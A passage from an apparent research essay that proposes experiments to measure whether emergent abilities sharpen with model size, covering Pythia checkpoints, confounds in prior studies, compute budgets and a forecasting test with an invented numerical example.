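The Pythia checkpoints could support a first test that needs little compute. Chen and colleagues measured sharpening in modular addition by dividing the spread of learning times by their mean. If ν were 2 in terms of parameter count, the same ratio in Pythia would shrink by a factor of about 5.4 from the smallest model to the largest. With ten seeds, the estimated spread would have an error of roughly 24%, so a change that large should be detectable. The analysis would have to treat runs that never learned as unfinished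 rather than drop them. The estimate would also be imprecise if learning times differ by only a few thousand steps, because the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

### Why existing results are hard to reuse

None of the studies in this table estimated ν.

| Study | Networks | Quantity varied | Quantity measured | Sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Small review classifiers | Amount of training data | Test accuracy | 16 widths |
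| Hong and Hong | Character-level transformer | Training steps | Word statistics | 1 |
| Alpay and Kilictas | Models from several families | Depth within a finished model | Unevenness of activity | 5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 | Share of MMLU questions | Accuracy and loss | 2 |
| Baherwani and colleagues | Pythia | Training steps | Time at which an ability appears | 5 |

Published models rarely differ only in size. Qwen, Gemma and Llama models also differ in training data, network design and training recipe. Even within one family, larger models are often deeper as well as wider. In the Qwen2.5 experiments, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the multiple-choice format from a smaller share of MMLU questions than the smaller model did. But it trained for five passes through the data, while the smaller model trained for only two, so size may not be the only cause.

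Benchmarks cause a different problem because they average over many skills. Suppose the skills in a benchmark have thresholds spread evenly between 2% and 6% of the training text. Even if each skill appeared abruptly, the average score would climb from 10% to 90% over a range of 3.2 percentage points at every model size, and a researcher would see a smooth crossover. Zhao's monograph describes the opposite error, in which scores on easy questions fall while scores on hard ones rise, so the total stays flat and then seems to jump. Testing one narrow skill at a time avoids both errors.

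A jump on a benchmark is also weak evidence about what happens inside the model. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) argues that a claim of emergence needs evidence of a new internal organisation that permits a simpler description of the system. The attention patterns in Pythia are a step towards such evidence, but they don't show how the change depends on size.

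### The cost of a sufficient grid

A minimal experiment might use six model sizes, ten values of the control parameter and 20 seeds for each combination, for a total of 1,200 training runs. This is feasible for small networks. Each of Zhao and colleagues' addition runs took up to six hours on one A100 data-centre GPU, so 1,200 of them would take at most 7,200 GPU-hours.

For language models, the largest size uses most of the compute. Suppose a study trains 200 models at each of six sizes, with 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 640 million parameters, and each model trains on 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 120N² operations. On a chip that sustains 120 trillion operations a second, the 1,000 runs at the five smaller sizes take about 1,900 chip-hours, and the 200 runs at 640 million parameters take about 23,000.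 Making every model 100 times larger would multiply the total by 10,000, to roughly 250 million chip-hours.

Resetting only the top layers of a pretrained model, as Zhao and colleagues did, takes much less compute than training from scratch. But all such runs share their lower layers, so they may vary less.

Twenty seeds are enough to detect moderate sharpening. Near the midpoint, the success rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Suppose neighbouring control values are separated by about a quarter of the range over which the success rate climbs from 10% to 90%. A fit to all ten control values then estimates the width of that range to within about 12%. Using the widths from the five smaller sizes, 1/ν can be estimated with an error of about 0.06. The experiment could easily distinguish ν = 2 from no sharpening, but it could not distinguish ν above about 9 from no sharpening.

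The control values can't be the same at every size. With ν = 2, the climb at 160 million parameters is a quarter as wide as at 10 million, so values spaced to suit the smallest model would be almost the full width of the climb apart at 160 million. The researcher needs some rough preliminary runs to choose the values for each size.

### A forecasting test

The grid skips sizes between 160 and 640 million parameters so that the researcher can test a forecast on the largest model. The researcher fits the five smaller sizes, then publishes f_c, ν, and the predicted curve at 640 million parameters with its uncertainty before training any model of that size. The data, architecture and training recipe must follow rules set in advance.

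The forecast should be compared with a simple baseline, which fits a sigmoid to the success rate as a function of log N, separately at each control value, and extends it to the larger model. This can work fairly well. Krakauer and colleagues quote accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. A sigmoid through the first two points predicts 99% for the third. That is too high, but it does predict the jump, so a scaling form has to do better to be useful.

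For an invented example, let f be the percentage of training text devoted to a skill, and suppose the five smaller sizes give f_c = 4, ν = 2 and

P = 1/(1 + e^(4 − x)), with x = (f − 4)√(N/10 million).

Ignoring noise, the two methods make these forecasts.

| Share of training text, f | Success rate at 160 million | Scaling form's forecast at 640 million | Plain sigmoid's forecast at 640 million |
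|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 4.5% | 12% | 50% | 20% |
| 5.0% | 50% | 98% | 77% |
| 6.0% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The forecasts differ most at f = 4.5%, so the researcher should concentrate the largest runs there. Ten successes in 20 runs would be about 87 times as probable under the scaling form as under the plain sigmoid, though errors in the fitted parameters would reduce this ratio. Extrapolating only to 320 million parameters would take less compute but be much less informative, because the forecast success rates at f = 4.5% would be 24% and 15%, too close for 20 runs to distinguish.
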